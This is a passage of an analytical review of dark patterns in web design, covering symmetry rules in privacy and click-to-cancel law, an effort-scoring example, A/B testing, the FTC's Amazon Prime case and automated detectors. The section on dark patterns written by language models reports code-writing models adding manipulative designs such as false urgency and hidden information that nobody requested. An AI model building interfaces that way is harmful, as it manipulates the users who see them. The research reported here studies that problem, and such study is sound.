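A test that stops before the final click also cannot show whether the request works. Tran and colleagues tested this by hand in March 2024 on 330 websites covered by the CCPA. They created a fictional Californian with an email address, a phone number and a publicly available postal address, and asked each company to stop selling or sharing that person's data. They completed any further steps that companies required after the form. Nearly 30% of the requests could not be submitted, failed or had an unclear outcome.

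*PrivAudit* (Dawoud, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) tests companies' promises against what their websites do. The team used language models to read privacy policies and a crawler to record cookies on 998 websites. Of the sites subject to the CCPA that claimed to honour Global Privacy Control, 39% set just as many advertising cookies when the browser sent that signal as without it. The team treats such a mismatch as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a violation. PrivAudit covers more websites than either of the other privacy studies, but it doesn't go through request forms, so it can't detect a form that makes people give up.

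### Security checks and obstacles

Some steps that slow people down also protect them. A data broker needs some proof of identity before it releases a personal file, because otherwise it could give a stalker a victim's address. Whether it needs a passport scan depends on what is in the file and whether a simpler check would do. Sun and colleagues counted excessive identity checks as "creating barriers", but the agent had to judge what was excessive. They suggest that future agents record the facts separately from the judgement and mark borderline cases as uncertain.

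The team avoided the problem with CAPTCHAs by telling the agent never to count them as dark patterns. This prevents many false alarms, but the agent would also have to ignore a CAPTCHA that a company put on its cancellation page but not on its sign-up page. Sheil and colleagues made a finer distinction in their study of news sites. They accepted that a confirmation message can prevent accidental cancellations, but considered it unnecessary to make people type "CONFIRM".

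*Regulating Dark Patterns* (2023) suggests using the sign-up process as a benchmark. It argues that a cancellation process isn't wrongful merely because it takes more effort than subscribing. But an easy sign-up can indicate how easy the company could have made cancellation, and the test is then whether the extra time, decisions or emotional pressure are unreasonable. The florist would struggle to pass, because it can start a subscription without a phone call and could presumably end one the same way. Data brokers are harder to assess, because most people never signed up with them, so there is usually no sign-up process to use as a comparison.

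## Symmetry rules as tests of a fair choice

A symmetry rule requires that one option be no harder to take than another. For example, if customers can start a flower subscription in three clicks, it seems reasonable to let them end it in about three. Lawmakers use these rules to require that refusing, leaving or choosing privacy take no more effort than the opposite, rather than listing forbidden tricks. A company that invents a new obstacle can therefore break the rule even if the obstacle isn't in any taxonomy. An auditor can compare the two routes without knowing what the designer intended.

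### What the laws require

California has a particularly detailed symmetry rule, which covers privacy requests and consent to the use of personal data. Under the regulations published by the state's privacy regulator, CPPA (2026), the route to more privacy "shall not be longer or more difficult or time-consuming" than the route to less. The rule works in one direction, so a website may make refusing easier than accepting. The regulations give several examples of asymmetrical designs:

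- Opting out of the sale of personal data takes more steps than opting in.
- A banner offers only "Accept All" and "Preferences", so refusing takes extra steps.
- The only possible answers are "Yes" and "Ask me later".
- The "yes" button is larger or more eye-catching than the "no" button.

A business that obtains consent through a dark pattern is in the same legal position as one that never obtained it.

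Article 7(3) of the GDPR sets a symmetry rule for withdrawing consent: "It shall be as easy to withdraw as to give consent." The rule for refusing consent comes from a separate requirement that consent be freely given. According to Dimova and colleagues, France's regulator and a European Data Protection Board task force hold that declining must be as easy as accepting. For their crawl, the team tested this by checking whether a banner has a clear "reject" option. They left out questions that need a subjective legal judgement, such as whether a site may shut out visitors who refuse.

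Sheil and colleagues quote a passage of the EU's Digital Services Act about cancellation procedures that are "significantly more cumbersome" than signing up. The word "significantly" could allow cancellation to take an extra click or two.

Germany's cancellation button rule prescribes a way to cancel regardless of how the customer signed up, so it isn't strictly a symmetry rule. Since July 2022, businesses that offer subscriptions to German consumers online have had to provide a button leading to a page where customers identify themselves and the contract. A second button on that page ends the contract, and a confirmation email should follow immediately. Sheil and colleagues report that a federation of German consumer groups checked about 840 websites in 2022. It found no cancellation button on 349 of them, hidden buttons on 65 and invalid labels on 38.

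The US "click-to-cancel" rule, the FTC's *Negative Option Rule* (2024), combined both approaches. It covered contracts in which the seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to keep paying. Sellers had to provide a "simple mechanism" for cancelling that was "at least as easy to use" as the one for signing up. They had to let customers who signed up online cancel online, and could not make them talk to an agent or chatbot unless they had done so to subscribe.

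The cancellation requirements never took effect. On 8 July 2025, six days before businesses had to comply, a federal appeals court struck down the whole rule because the FTC had not carried out a required preliminary analysis. The failure was procedural, so the decision doesn't show that a symmetry rule would be unlawful. The decision revived a 1973 rule that covers only arrangements such as book-of-the-month clubs. The FTC's *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026) puts the number of sellers affected at about 25. Subscription Insider's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Click-to-Cancel Vacatur* reports that the agency formally restored the old text in February 2026. A 2010 federal law still requires "simple mechanisms" for stopping recurring charges on online sales, but it doesn't require cancelling to be as easy as signing up.

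Complaints about these contracts rose from at least 33 a day in late 2020 to more than 90 a day in 2025, according to the FTC. In March 2026 the agency began a new rulemaking, which could lead to amendments or to no further action (Covington, *FTC launches new rulemaking on the negative option rule*, 2026). New York City passed its own click-to-cancel rules in July (Bode, *NYC Passes Click To Cancel Rules As Lina Khan Lives On*, 2026).

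### A measure of effort

None of these laws defines effort precisely enough for a program to calculate it. Researchers have measured parts of it separately. Sheil and colleagues recorded clicks, the personal data a site demanded, surveys and retention offers, while the DarkDialogs project measured the size and reading difficulty of consent banners. A simple specification could combine five components for each option:

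- **c** is the number of clicks.
- **s** is the number of screens the user has to get through.
- **f** is the number of required fields.
- **w** is the number of words the user has to read.
- **v** is the visual burden, from 0 for the most prominent control on the screen to 1 for an invisible one.

The last component, visual burden, depends on a control's visual weight. This weight can be defined as the control's area in pixels multiplied by (contrast ratio − 1), so an invisible control has zero weight. The control's visual burden is then 1 minus the ratio of its weight to the largest weight on the same screen. If a route has several screens, its visual burden is the highest value among them.

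One possible total is:

effort = c + 2s + 5f + w/4 + 10v

These weights are invented, but the first four roughly represent seconds: one for a click, two for taking in a new screen, five for filling in a field, and a quarter for each word. A design passes the test if effort(refuse) ≤ effort(accept).

Suppose the florist's consent banner has 40 words, a green "Accept all" button and a small grey "Settings" link. The button measures 200 by 50 pixels and has a contrast ratio of 5, so its weight is 10,000 × (5 − 1) = 40,000. The link measures 80 by 25 pixels and has a contrast ratio of 3, so its weight is 2,000 × (3 − 1) = 4,000. The link's visual burden is therefore 1 − 4,000/40,000 = 0.9. The link opens a second screen with another 60 words, where the visitor can save a refusal.

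The florist also sells a weekly subscription. To sign up, customers fill in nine fields with their name, login, address and card details. They no longer have to phone to cancel, but they still have to find a faint link, answer a survey question and turn down a half-price offer.

| Option | Clicks | Screens | Fields | Words | Visual burden | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept cookies | 1 | 1 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 13 |
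| Refuse cookies | 2 | 2 | 0 | 100 | 0.9 | 40 |
| Start subscription | 3 | 3 | 9 | 160 | 0 | 94 |
| Cancel subscription | 6 | 5 | 1 | 200 | 0.8 | 79 |

The banner fails the test. If the florist replaces "Settings" with an equally faint "Reject all" link, refusing takes one click and one screen, but its effort is still 22, compared with 13 for accepting. An auditor who counted only clicks would pass this version. The florist could pass the full test by giving the two buttons the same size and contrast.

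The subscription passes, even though cancelling takes twice as many clicks as signing up. The nine fields in the sign-up form add 45 points, which in effect lets the florist add 45 points of obstruction to cancellation. The florist could still add 15 points to the cancellation process, enough for another page with a 48-word offer and one more click (2 + 12 + 1). Adding fields to the sign-up form would allow even more obstruction.

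### Passing each component separately

An auditor can close this loophole by comparing each component separately and requiring that cancelling take no more clicks, screens, fields or words than signing up, and impose no greater visual burden. The florist's subscription then fails on every component except fields.

A design passes the component test exactly when it passes the weighted test under every set of non-negative weights. If cancelling is worse on one component, a large enough weight on that component makes the total fail. The component test is therefore useful when a company and a regulator can't agree on how much weight to give a form field relative to a click.

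The rule can also be too strict. If cancelling took four clicks but only 20 words and no fields, nearly everyone would find it easier than signing up, but it would still fail by one click. A workable version needs some tolerance, such as one extra click or 10% more words, and the size of that tolerance is a policy choice.

California's wording is closer to the component test because a path breaks the rule if it is longer *or* more difficult *or* more time-consuming. The FTC described its requirement as symmetry in time, burden, expense and ease of use, while allowing the two mechanisms to differ. The five components above don't include expense, so an auditor would have to add it to catch a florist that takes orders on a free phone line and cancellations on a premium-rate one.

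The result also depends on where the count starts. In California's example, the count of opt-out steps starts when the user clicks the "Do Not Sell or Share My Personal Information" link, so it excludes the effort of finding that link. In Sheil and colleagues' study, three of the eight German news sites let customers finish cancelling with one more click after pressing "cancel", but the whole process took four or five clicks. The FTC warned that a clearly labelled cancel button in the account settings would not be enough if the settings were hard to find. The count for both routes should therefore start from the same place, such as the home page.

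Timing real customers would be better than inventing weights. In its 2026 rulemaking, the FTC asks how long people take to enrol and to cancel, on average and at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. A regulator could require symmetry at each percentile, so that a cancellation process most people finish quickly would still fail if slower customers took longer to cancel than to enrol.

### Manipulative designs that pass

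Symmetry tests can catch obstruction, unequal buttons and preselected boxes, because unticking a box takes an extra click. They are much worse at catching manipulative language. The florist could put any of these above or on two identical buttons:

- **Shaming:** "Yes, remind me about Mother's Day" and "No, I'll disappoint my mother again".
- **A trick question:** "Would you prefer not to decline our weekly bouquet?", with "Yes" and "No".
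- **A false claim:** "This offer ends in 10 minutes", when it doesn't.

In each case, both options have the same number of clicks, screens, fields and words, and the buttons look alike. But in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment, a question like the second one led many people to accept a plan without realising it.

Hidden information is an even bigger problem for the measure. If the florist removes the price from the page, people have fewer words to read, so the florist gets a lower effort score by telling customers less.

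Rules about content can supplement symmetry rules. California's regulations prohibit double negatives, misleading statements and omissions in privacy choices. For example, a business can't put "Yes" and "No" next to the statement "Do Not Sell or Share My Personal Information". It also can't use a countdown to hurry people into consenting in exchange for a discount that isn't limited. These rules would cover the trick question and the false deadline if they appeared in a privacy choice. None of the regulations' examples involves shaming, so a regulator would probably have to address it under the general ban on designs that interfere with people's ability to choose.

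Rules about what an interface says bring back the difficulties that symmetry rules were meant to avoid. A program can compare two buttons from a screenshot, but it would need repeated visits or company records to check whether a deadline is real, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a joke is shaming.

### Extra effort that protects people

Some good designs fail a symmetry test. Suppose a florist's customer has an account with ten years of friends' addresses and birthdays. Before deleting it, the florist shows an extra screen with a 32-word warning that the data can't be recovered and a button to confirm. This adds 11 points of effort (2 + 8 + 1), so deletion would fail the test if it were otherwise as easy as creating the account. Most customers would probably still want the warning, because an account created by mistake can be deleted, but deleting one by mistake may lose everything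 in it.

Identity checks can fail the test for the same reason. A florist can take an order from anyone but shouldn't let a stranger cancel it. The FTC considered existing methods such as two-factor authentication (for example, a code sent to the customer's phone) more than sufficient to confirm who was cancelling.

A rule can allow for these cases by leaving specified steps out of the total:

effort(refuse) − effort(permitted steps) ≤ effort(accept)

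Companies would then have a reason to disguise obstacles as permitted steps. For example, the florist could put its half-price offer on the same screen as the deletion warning. The FTC struggled with this problem when it drafted the click-to-cancel rule. It originally proposed that sellers get customers' consent before presenting a "save", which included discounts, reasons to stay and "similar information". Businesses objected that customers might not learn about serious consequences of cancelling, such as losing access to emergency services. The agency dropped the proposal, partly because it could have blocked discounts that customers wanted and warnings about lost data. However, it said offers could still break the rule if they made cancelling unreasonably slow or difficult.

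A narrower exception might work better. It could permit one screen that describes only the consequences of the customer's decision, and count any offer there as ordinary effort. In 2026 the FTC asked, among other things, how many customers accept retention offers, how much they save, and how much longer cancelling takes for those who decline. The answers would help show whether such offers deserve their own exception.

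### Two equally difficult options

A company can also satisfy a symmetry rule by making both options difficult. A gym might require people to join in person and return in person to leave. Both take the same effort, but someone who gives up on leaving keeps paying, while someone who gives up on joining pays nothing. A symmetry rule doesn't account for this difference because it compares only the effort each action takes.

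Under California's regulations, closing a cookie pop-up doesn't count as consent. If accepting and refusing cookies both take six clicks, visitors who give up should therefore be treated as not having consented, though the banner still wastes their time.

Absolute limits on effort address this problem. California separately prohibits "unnecessary burden or friction" in privacy requests, including unnecessary waits and duplicate forms. The FTC's requirement that cancellation be simple applied even where signing up was complicated. Sellers that signed customers up in person would also have had to let them cancel online or by phone, and they couldn't have taken cancellation calls only between midnight and 3 a.m., even if those were their normal business hours. NCTA, a trade group for cable companies, objected that requiring simple cancellation could be asymmetrical when enrolment was complex.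 That is true, but customers have no reason to want a complicated cancellation process just because signing up was complicated.

Another solution is to compare each option with a neutral reference design that includes only the steps the task needs. The reference might be an identity check and a warning for deleting an account, or a short online form for leaving a gym. The test becomes effort(refuse) ≤ effort(reference), which catches designs that make both options equally burdensome without penalising useful safeguards.

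Companies and regulators will often disagree about which steps are necessary, so someone has to choose the reference process. Germany settled much of this for subscriptions by prescribing how cancellation must work. Elsewhere, a company's own designs can provide a benchmark. According to Sheil and colleagues, Amazon agreed in July 2022 to let Prime members in the EU cancel in two clicks. The FTC alleged that American members needed at least six, and the two-click version didn't reach the United States until April 2023. An auditor could have used it as the reference for the American process, since Amazon had shown that two clicks were enough.

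## Company experiments and designs that no one intended as manipulation

A company may have made its subscription hard to cancel on purpose, or it may have kept whichever design lost the fewest subscribers. Companies often use A/B tests to choose between designs, which can lead them to adopt a dark pattern even if nobody at the company wants to mislead customers.

### How a test can choose a dark pattern

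Suppose the online florist also sells a glass vase. In February, when the vase is popular, a copywriter suggests adding "Selling fast" to its page. The florist's testing software randomly shows 10,000 visitors the old page and another 10,000 the new one. Visitors make 300 purchases from the old page and 360 from the new one.

To check whether the difference could be due to chance, the software divides it by the variation expected if the message had no effect. The purchase rates are 3.0% and 3.6%, or 3.3% overall:

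z = (0.036 − 0.030) / √(0.033 × 0.967 × (1/10,000 + 1/10,000)) ≈ 2.4

A gap this large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. That is below a common cut-off of 5%, so the software switches all visitors to the new page.

By June the vase is selling slowly, but the message is still on the page. Nobody decided to deceive anyone. The copywriter's claim was true in February, the software calculated the results correctly, and the manager had only approved a rule that winning pages go live. The software recorded which page people saw and whether they bought the vase, but not whether the message was true or whether buyers regretted their purchase. A false message that sold as many vases would have won the same test. Similar selection could affect a chatbot tuned for engagement.

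Repeated tests can also make a misleading design hard to remove. Once a misleading message has raised sales, a page without it will probably lose the next test. Amazon employees described a similar problem in a 2020 memo about Prime, the company's subscription for fast delivery and other services. They warned of a "clarity debt", according to the memo as quoted in the FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction* (2023). Amazon had been judging changes by comparing sign-ups with those from the existing process, so clearer designs looked like failures.

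### What Amazon knew

The FTC accused Amazon of enrolling millions of people in Prime without their consent and making it difficult for them to leave. According to the complaint, Amazon judged its Prime team largely on subscriber numbers, while it judged a separate design team partly on how many customer frustrations it eliminated. Researchers on the design team had been studying accidental sign-ups since 2016. The complaint describes four rounds of attempts to fix the problem:

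| Year | Proposed change | Effect on sign-ups | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Replace "Get FREE two-day shipping" with "Start your 30-day FREE trial", and make the price and renewal terms clearer | Fell in a test | Prime team ended the project |
| 2019 | Make declining easier, for example with a button instead of a link | Expected to fall | Executive allowed only changes "while not hurting signups" |
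| 2020 | Add a "No thanks" button, show the price outside the small print, and label the sign-up button more clearly | Fell after the September launch | Executives reversed the changes |
| 2021 | Make signing up clearer and cancelling simpler | Expected to fall | No changes at first, then some after the FTC began investigating |

Amazon called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. Customers on a computer had to get through four pages with 15 options. In December 2020 an internal working group reported that some people left the process early, wrongly believing they had cancelled. A 2021 memo raised the possibility of one-click cancellation for everyone.

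The name is weak evidence, since it could have been an office joke. The FTC's more serious allegation is that Amazon measured the process by how many cancellations it prevented. By that measure, a customer who couldn't work out how to cancel counted as a success, just like one who decided to stay.

The fall in sign-ups doesn't show how many people had been joining by accident, because a less enticing button might also put off people who would have liked Prime. But Amazon also asked departing customers why they were leaving, and some said they had never meant to join. In September 2020 it estimated how many subscribers didn't know they were members. Both figures are redacted in the public complaint, which also alleges that one executive said Amazon was "okay" with the situation because people who joined unknowingly would discover how good Prime was and stay.

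The complaint presents only the FTC's side. However, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington found on 17 September 2025 that Amazon had broken the law by collecting billing information before disclosing all of Prime's important terms, according to the court's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction* (2025). A jury trial began five days later, and the parties settled on its fourth day, according to Goodwin's *FTC settles with Amazon over enrollment and cancellation processes for Prime memberships* (2025). The jury never decided the remaining claims.

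Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimated that the problems had affected 35 million people. Amazon also has to provide a clear way to decline Prime and let people cancel through the same medium they used to join. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations. According to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025), it said it works hard to make joining and cancelling "clear and simple".

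The internal documents don't establish whether anyone originally designed the sign-up pages to trick people. They are much better evidence that executives later knew about the accidental sign-ups and kept the design that caused them.

### What designers say

Baroni and colleagues note that many developers work under strict directives and performance metrics that put engagement and revenue ahead of ethical design. Interviews and surveys suggest that designers' views are mixed. In *Deceptive Patterns: UX and Web Designers' Perspectives*, Silvennoinen, Havinen and colleagues (2026) studied 34 designers and found that they were strongly committed to avoiding dark patterns, although their companies generally had no policy on them. The designers' reasons for using dark patterns included benefits to users as well as to the business. Their reasons for avoiding them included their values, legal risks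 and possible damage to the business.

Dark patterns can also spread by imitation. Zhang-Kennedy, Keleher and Valiquette (2024), in *Navigating the Gray*, interviewed 23 designers about privacy and found that convention was one of the factors in their decisions. A designer who copies a familiar cookie banner may never think about why its "reject" button is faint. *Privacy Starts with UI* warns that designers under pressure to collect data may normalise dark patterns by reusing them.

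In *When Designers Meet GenAI*, Ye, Hu and colleagues tested whether designers recognise dark patterns in their own work. They asked 17 professionals in the United States to create interfaces such as cookie banners and account deletion pages using Figma Make, an AI tool that turns written descriptions into working designs. Fewer than a quarter had heard of dark patterns. Even after the researchers introduced the concept, most failed to identify them in the designs they had generated. Many thought these designs were good for both users and businesses, and said they would use them in real products.

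The study's consent form may have contributed to this approval. It defined dark patterns as designs that "may influence users' decisions in ways they did not intend", and the researchers deliberately left out words such as "deceptive". This avoided pushing participants towards disapproval, but it also made dark patterns sound fairly harmless.

Designers can sincerely oppose dark patterns and still fail to notice them in their own designs. Interviews are less useful for measuring how often designers deceive people deliberately, because those who do have good reason not to admit it.

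### Dark patterns written by language models

AI tools can add dark patterns that nobody requested. In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked four language models to write code for 15 components of a shopping site, such as a search panel, a deals banner and a membership cancellation page. They instructed each model to act as an expert web developer and make the component resemble one on a real site.

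One version of the instructions gave no further goals. Another added nine business goals, including maximising sales and minimising abandoned baskets. A third added seven usability rules, such as giving users clear feedback. None included an instruction to deceive. Each model produced six examples of every combination, for a total of 1,080 components.

| Instructions | Components with a dark pattern | Total dark patterns |
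|---|---|---|
| Usability rules | 46.7% | 263 |
| No added goals | 52.5% | 294 |
| Business goals | 68.3% | 504 |

Business goals significantly increased the share of components with dark patterns, but the reduction from the usability rules could be due to chance. Overall, 55.8% of components had a dark pattern, ranging from 46.3% for DeepSeek-V3 to 60.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models may behave differently. All 72 deals banners had a dark pattern, compared with 5.6% of search panels.

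These rates depend on a broad definition of dark patterns. Of the 1,061 counted, 226 used colour to encourage action, such as a bright red button. Another 114 involved hidden information, often a form that asked for an email address without explaining how the shop would use it. A real shop might explain this elsewhere on the page, but the models were building isolated components.

At first, the four annotators couldn't judge intent from appearance alone, so they had the models explain their design choices and describe when each component would appear. One stated reason for using red was to "create urgency". The annotators found the explanations especially useful for identifying forced registration, because a sign-up form with no close button is a problem only if it blocks people who want to do something else. But a model's explanation is also generated text, and it may not reveal why the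 model chose the colour. Shoppers would never see the explanation, so two identical buttons could affect them in the same way but get different labels.

The study also compares its results with Mathur and colleagues' crawl of shopping sites. Interface interference made up 63.2% of the models' dark patterns but only 5.6% of those the crawl found. The crawl was text-based and missed most visual tricks, so the difference doesn't show that language models use more of them than people do.

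The team then tried to reduce dark patterns by changing the instructions for two of the models. On six kinds of component, the rate of dark patterns was 54.2% with no added goals, 48.6% when the instructions said to avoid deceptive designs, 45.8% when they defined such designs, and 38.9% when they listed human values such as privacy and informed consent. The paper calls listing values the most effective approach, but the differences between the instructions weren't statistically significant. Most of the improvement came from Gemini, while DeepSeek's rate hardly changed.

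Commercial design tools have similar problems. Ye and colleagues ran their participants' prompts through three of them. None had built-in protection against dark patterns, and all three produced them. Prompts with ethical or privacy requirements helped, but faulty reasoning or incorrectly combined templates still led some tools to produce dark patterns that the designer had actively tried to avoid.

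### Should the definition require intent?

Researchers disagree about whether a design must be intentional to count as a dark pattern. Li and colleagues describe dark patterns as "intentionally crafted designs". *Playful but Persuasive* (2025), a study of children's apps, uses Mathur and colleagues' definition, which doesn't include intent.

Including intent in the definition of a dark pattern makes sense for assigning blame. A florist that forgot to remove an outdated message deserves milder treatment than a shop that invents sales figures, even if both pages say "Selling fast". "Dark pattern" also sounds like an accusation, which seems unfair to a small shop that unknowingly used a bad design from an AI tool.

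But the message misleads customers in June whatever the florist intended. Testing software has no intention to deceive anyone, and each person involved may have made a reasonable decision. Intent is also hard to prove without internal documents, and requiring proof of it could encourage companies to avoid writing problems down. According to the complaint, when an Amazon manager raised concerns in a group email, a vice-president replied that it was "not appropriate to have this conversation over email".

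It is better to leave intent out of the definition of a dark pattern and consider it when deciding on penalties. The FTC Act already makes a similar distinction. A company can break the law without meaning to deceive anyone, but civil penalties like Amazon's require that it knew, or can fairly be presumed to have known, that its conduct was unlawful.

A company's knowledge of a design can change over time. If customers tell a florist in June that a message on its website is false and the message is still there in July, the florist can no longer call it an oversight.

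### Measuring regret in company tests

The florist's test would have been more informative if it had also counted returns. Suppose the results after 30 days were:

| | Old page | "Selling fast" page |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 300 | 360 |
| Returns | 30 | 75 |
| Purchases kept | 270 | 285 |

The new page still sold 60 more vases but also led to 45 more returns. The remaining difference of 15 sales gives a z of about 0.6, which could easily be due to chance. If the florist had decided in advance to judge the pages by purchases kept, it would have had no good reason to adopt the message.

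A test of a subscription would have to continue well past the first bill. Refunds and cancellations also underestimate regret if they are hard to get. A company with a process like Iliad would record fewer cancellations because cancelling was difficult.

Low use is another possible sign of an unwanted subscription. Amazon's settlement provides automatic refunds of up to $51 to people who joined through the disputed pages and used no more than three Prime benefits in any 12-month period. A company could count low-use customers in its own tests and ask a random sample of new subscribers whether they had meant to join.

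None of these measurements would show whether "Selling fast" was true. The florist could link the message to its sales records so that it appears only when sales pass a set rate. It could also compare new pages with a plain, accurate version, rather than with the winner of the last test, to avoid repeating an old mistake.

The law firm Proskauer suggests that subscription companies may need to keep testing records, screenshots and earlier versions of their pages. These would help an investigator work out when a design became misleading and what the company knew, which also gives companies a reason not to keep them voluntarily. Under its settlement, Amazon must for five years keep complaints, refund requests and a copy of every screen in Prime's American sign-up and cancellation processes. The order doesn't specifically require it to keep the results of its A/B tests.

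## What automated detectors miss

Outside investigators rarely have a company's test records, so they must work from what a visitor can observe. Each way of observing a website or app reveals some dark patterns but not others.

| Evidence | Dark patterns it suits | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Page text | Confirmshaming, trick questions, urgency and scarcity messages | Colour, size and position; whether a claim is true |
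| A single screen | Unequal buttons, disguised advertisements, tiny close buttons | Earlier and later pages; whether the user or the service ticked a box |
| Repeated visits | Countdowns that restart, stock numbers that follow a schedule | Real stock levels; invented numbers that vary plausibly |
| Full flows | Hidden costs, obstructed cancellation, refusals that don't work | Anything after the test ends; pages the software can't reach |

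Examining a full user flow reveals the most, but it doesn't replace the other methods. Going through a florist's checkout once can't show whether today's sale will still be on tomorrow.

### How many types detectors cover

Li and colleagues compiled 68 types of dark patterns from 113 publications and checked which of them eight automated detectors look for. Their study extends a 2024 conference paper by team member Liming Nie and others.

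The six detectors that read text covered 22 types, and the two that analyse images covered 19. Ten types were in both groups, so the eight detectors together covered 31 of the 68 types, or 46%. No detector covered the other 37, and no single detector covered more than 15 types.

Even 31 is a generous count, because the team recorded what each detector was meant to find without running any of them. They credited Yada and colleagues' text classifier with 15 types because it was trained on examples from Mathur and colleagues' 15 types, but it decides only whether a text is a dark pattern, not which kind. They also credited a detector based on a language model with finding forced registration, though only 4% of its alarms for that type were correct. On the other hand, the eight detectors didn't include any of the programs that check cookie banners.

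Tools from 2025 and 2026 detect some, but not all, of the types that earlier tools missed. Shi and colleagues' DPGuard covers 21 categories, including hidden information and intermediate currencies, such as gems that players must buy with real money to make purchases in a game. The agent in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* looks for conflicting information, information without context, feedforward ambiguity and privacy mazes. Singh and colleagues test cookie banners for complex language. None of these seven types had a detector in the 2024 count, so adding them would raise the total to at least 38 of 68 types, or 56%. The figure is rough because the definitions don't match exactly.

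Other recent tools are narrower. The detector in *What You See Is Not What AI Gets* has an F1 of 0.82 but covers only seven privacy-related types. *Understanding the Sneaky Patterns of Pop-up Windows in the Mobile Ecosystem* (2025) presents a program that explores apps and looks for five patterns in pop-ups. None of these studies includes a detector for infinite scrolling or for games that make players return at set times.

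### Why detectors miss dark patterns

Some dark patterns work by leaving information out. Shi and colleagues give the example of an app that offers seven free days without showing the price charged afterwards. A detector that searches for suspicious phrases finds none. To detect an omission, a program needs a list of what should be on the page. Singh and colleagues could write one for cookie banners because the GDPR requires sites to say why they collect data. Their program flags any banner whose first screen contains none of 50 phrases that describe a purpose. About 14% of those flags were wrong. Writing such a list for every kind of checkout page would be much harder.

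Detectors also miss facts that are available only inside the company. People who work in and around regulation told Rossi and Parkin that they could look for tracking identifiers in a browser, but that a company can also create them on its own server. Regulators would then need access to the server to find them.

Detectors can also miss a dark pattern when the evidence appears only later. Li and colleagues describe "address book leeching", where an app asks for a user's contacts to find friends and then keeps them for some other purpose. The request looks normal, and the misuse may not become apparent until weeks later.

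A company may show a design to only some of its users. Suppose a florist is testing a false "Selling fast" message on one visitor in ten. A crawler that visits the site once has a 90% chance of missing the message. Even if it visits ten times, each with a clean browser, it has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of never seeing it.

Logins, paywalls and bot barriers hide whole sections of a service from automated detectors. The detector in *Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces* missed designs several clicks deep or behind paywalls because its crawler followed a fixed route. Published recall figures can leave out dark patterns that a detector never reached. The data-broker agent's recall of 74% covers only the 87% of labelled sites where it finished the process. If dark patterns were equally common on the other sites and all of them counted as missed, its recall across all the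 sites would be about 65%.

A classifier trained on English also couldn't read the text in Chinese apps, where the 2025 study of pop-ups found deceptive ones more often. Singh and colleagues' program translates banners into English before checking them. This works for ordinary statements, but translation might remove the confusing grammar that a trick question relies on.

Some patterns are too rare to train on. In the four datasets that Li and colleagues examined, low-stock messages and tiny close buttons each had more than 600 examples, while six types, including hidden costs, had fewer than ten. A model can score well on such data while learning almost nothing about the rare types.

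Recall also depends on who labels the test data, because a dark pattern that nobody labelled can't count as a miss. In *User Perceptions of Deceptive In-Vehicle Infotainment User Interfaces* (2026), 5 of 26 annotators with training in interface design or privacy found no dark patterns in car touchscreens, although the full audit identified 17 kinds. Some of the five may have examined systems that had very few. Software sometimes detects dark patterns that people overlook. An official at a consumer protection agency told Rossi and Parkin that a language model had found more possible dark patterns than the agency's staff, and that many of its suggestions were worth considering.

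### When most alarms are false

Specificity is the share of clean sites that a detector correctly leaves unflagged. Suppose a detector has a recall of 75% and a specificity of 95%, so it wrongly flags 5% of clean sites. These are the results for 10,000 sites, depending on how common the dark pattern is:

| | 11% have the pattern | 1% have the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Sites with the pattern | 1,100 | 100 |
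| Correct alarms (75% of these) | 825 | 75 |
| Clean sites | 8,900 | 9,900 |
| False alarms (5% of these) | 445 | 495 |
| All alarms | 1,270 | 570 |
| Precision | 825 / 1,270 = 65% | 75 / 570 = 13% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but in the second its false alarms far outnumber the real cases.

About 11% of the shops in Mathur and colleagues' crawl had at least one dark pattern, but most individual types were much rarer. The crawl found hidden costs on only five of about 11,000 shops. If that is the true rate, fewer than one in 100 of this detector's hidden-cost alarms would be correct.

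Finding every dark pattern (perfect recall) would raise precision in the second column only from 13% to 17%, whereas raising specificity to 99.9% would raise it to 88%. High specificity is difficult to reach because harmless designs often resemble dark patterns. In *Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces*, the false alarms came mainly from legitimate marketing pop-ups, cookie notices and welcome screens, which are common on the web.

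### Reading published figures

Researchers usually test detectors on collections where dark patterns are far more common than on the web. Mansur and colleagues used 258 screenshots with dark patterns and 243 without, and Shi and colleagues' dataset is also split almost evenly. On a test set like these, the detector in the table above would have a precision of 94%. Recall and specificity are more useful because they don't depend directly on how common dark patterns are in the test set, though they can still change if sites outside it are harder to judge.

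A detector's accuracy can be misleading when nearly every site has the pattern it looks for. Singh and colleagues report 99% accuracy at detecting banners that don't explain what a cookie is. But 490 of their roughly 500 test banners lacked an explanation, so a program that flagged every banner would have been 98% accurate. Their figures imply that the detector wrongly flagged about two of the nine or so banners that did explain it.

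The sample had too few banners that charge people for refusing cookies, so the researchers added European news sites to reach 26 examples. The detector's precision for these was 89%, with about three false alarms among some 470 other banners. If only 1% of banners charged for refusal, the same error rates would give a precision of about 60%. This estimate is rough because it depends on only about three false alarms.

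Prevalence figures need similar care. The detector in the table would flag 12.7% of sites when the true share is 11%, which is fairly close. When the true share is 1%, it would flag 5.7%. Researchers who know the error rates can correct for them:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

For the second case, this gives (0.057 − 0.05) / (0.75 − 0.05) = 0.01, which is correct. But the correction is sensitive to small errors in the false alarm rate. If the researchers estimated the rate at 6% instead of 5%, the formula would give a negative share.

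Checking more pages per site makes it more likely that a detector will wrongly flag the site. Shi and colleagues analysed an average of about 12 screens per website. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of clean screens and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 12 screens on 46% of clean sites. Errors on the same site tend to be correlated, so the real figure would be lower, but a finding that "half of websites have at least one dark pattern" could still result largely from false alarms.

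The most important thing to know about a prevalence figure is whether people checked the cases the detector flagged, as Mathur and colleagues did. False positives can make an unchecked count too high, and missed patterns can make it too low, so it can't be treated as a lower bound.

### Designing around a detector

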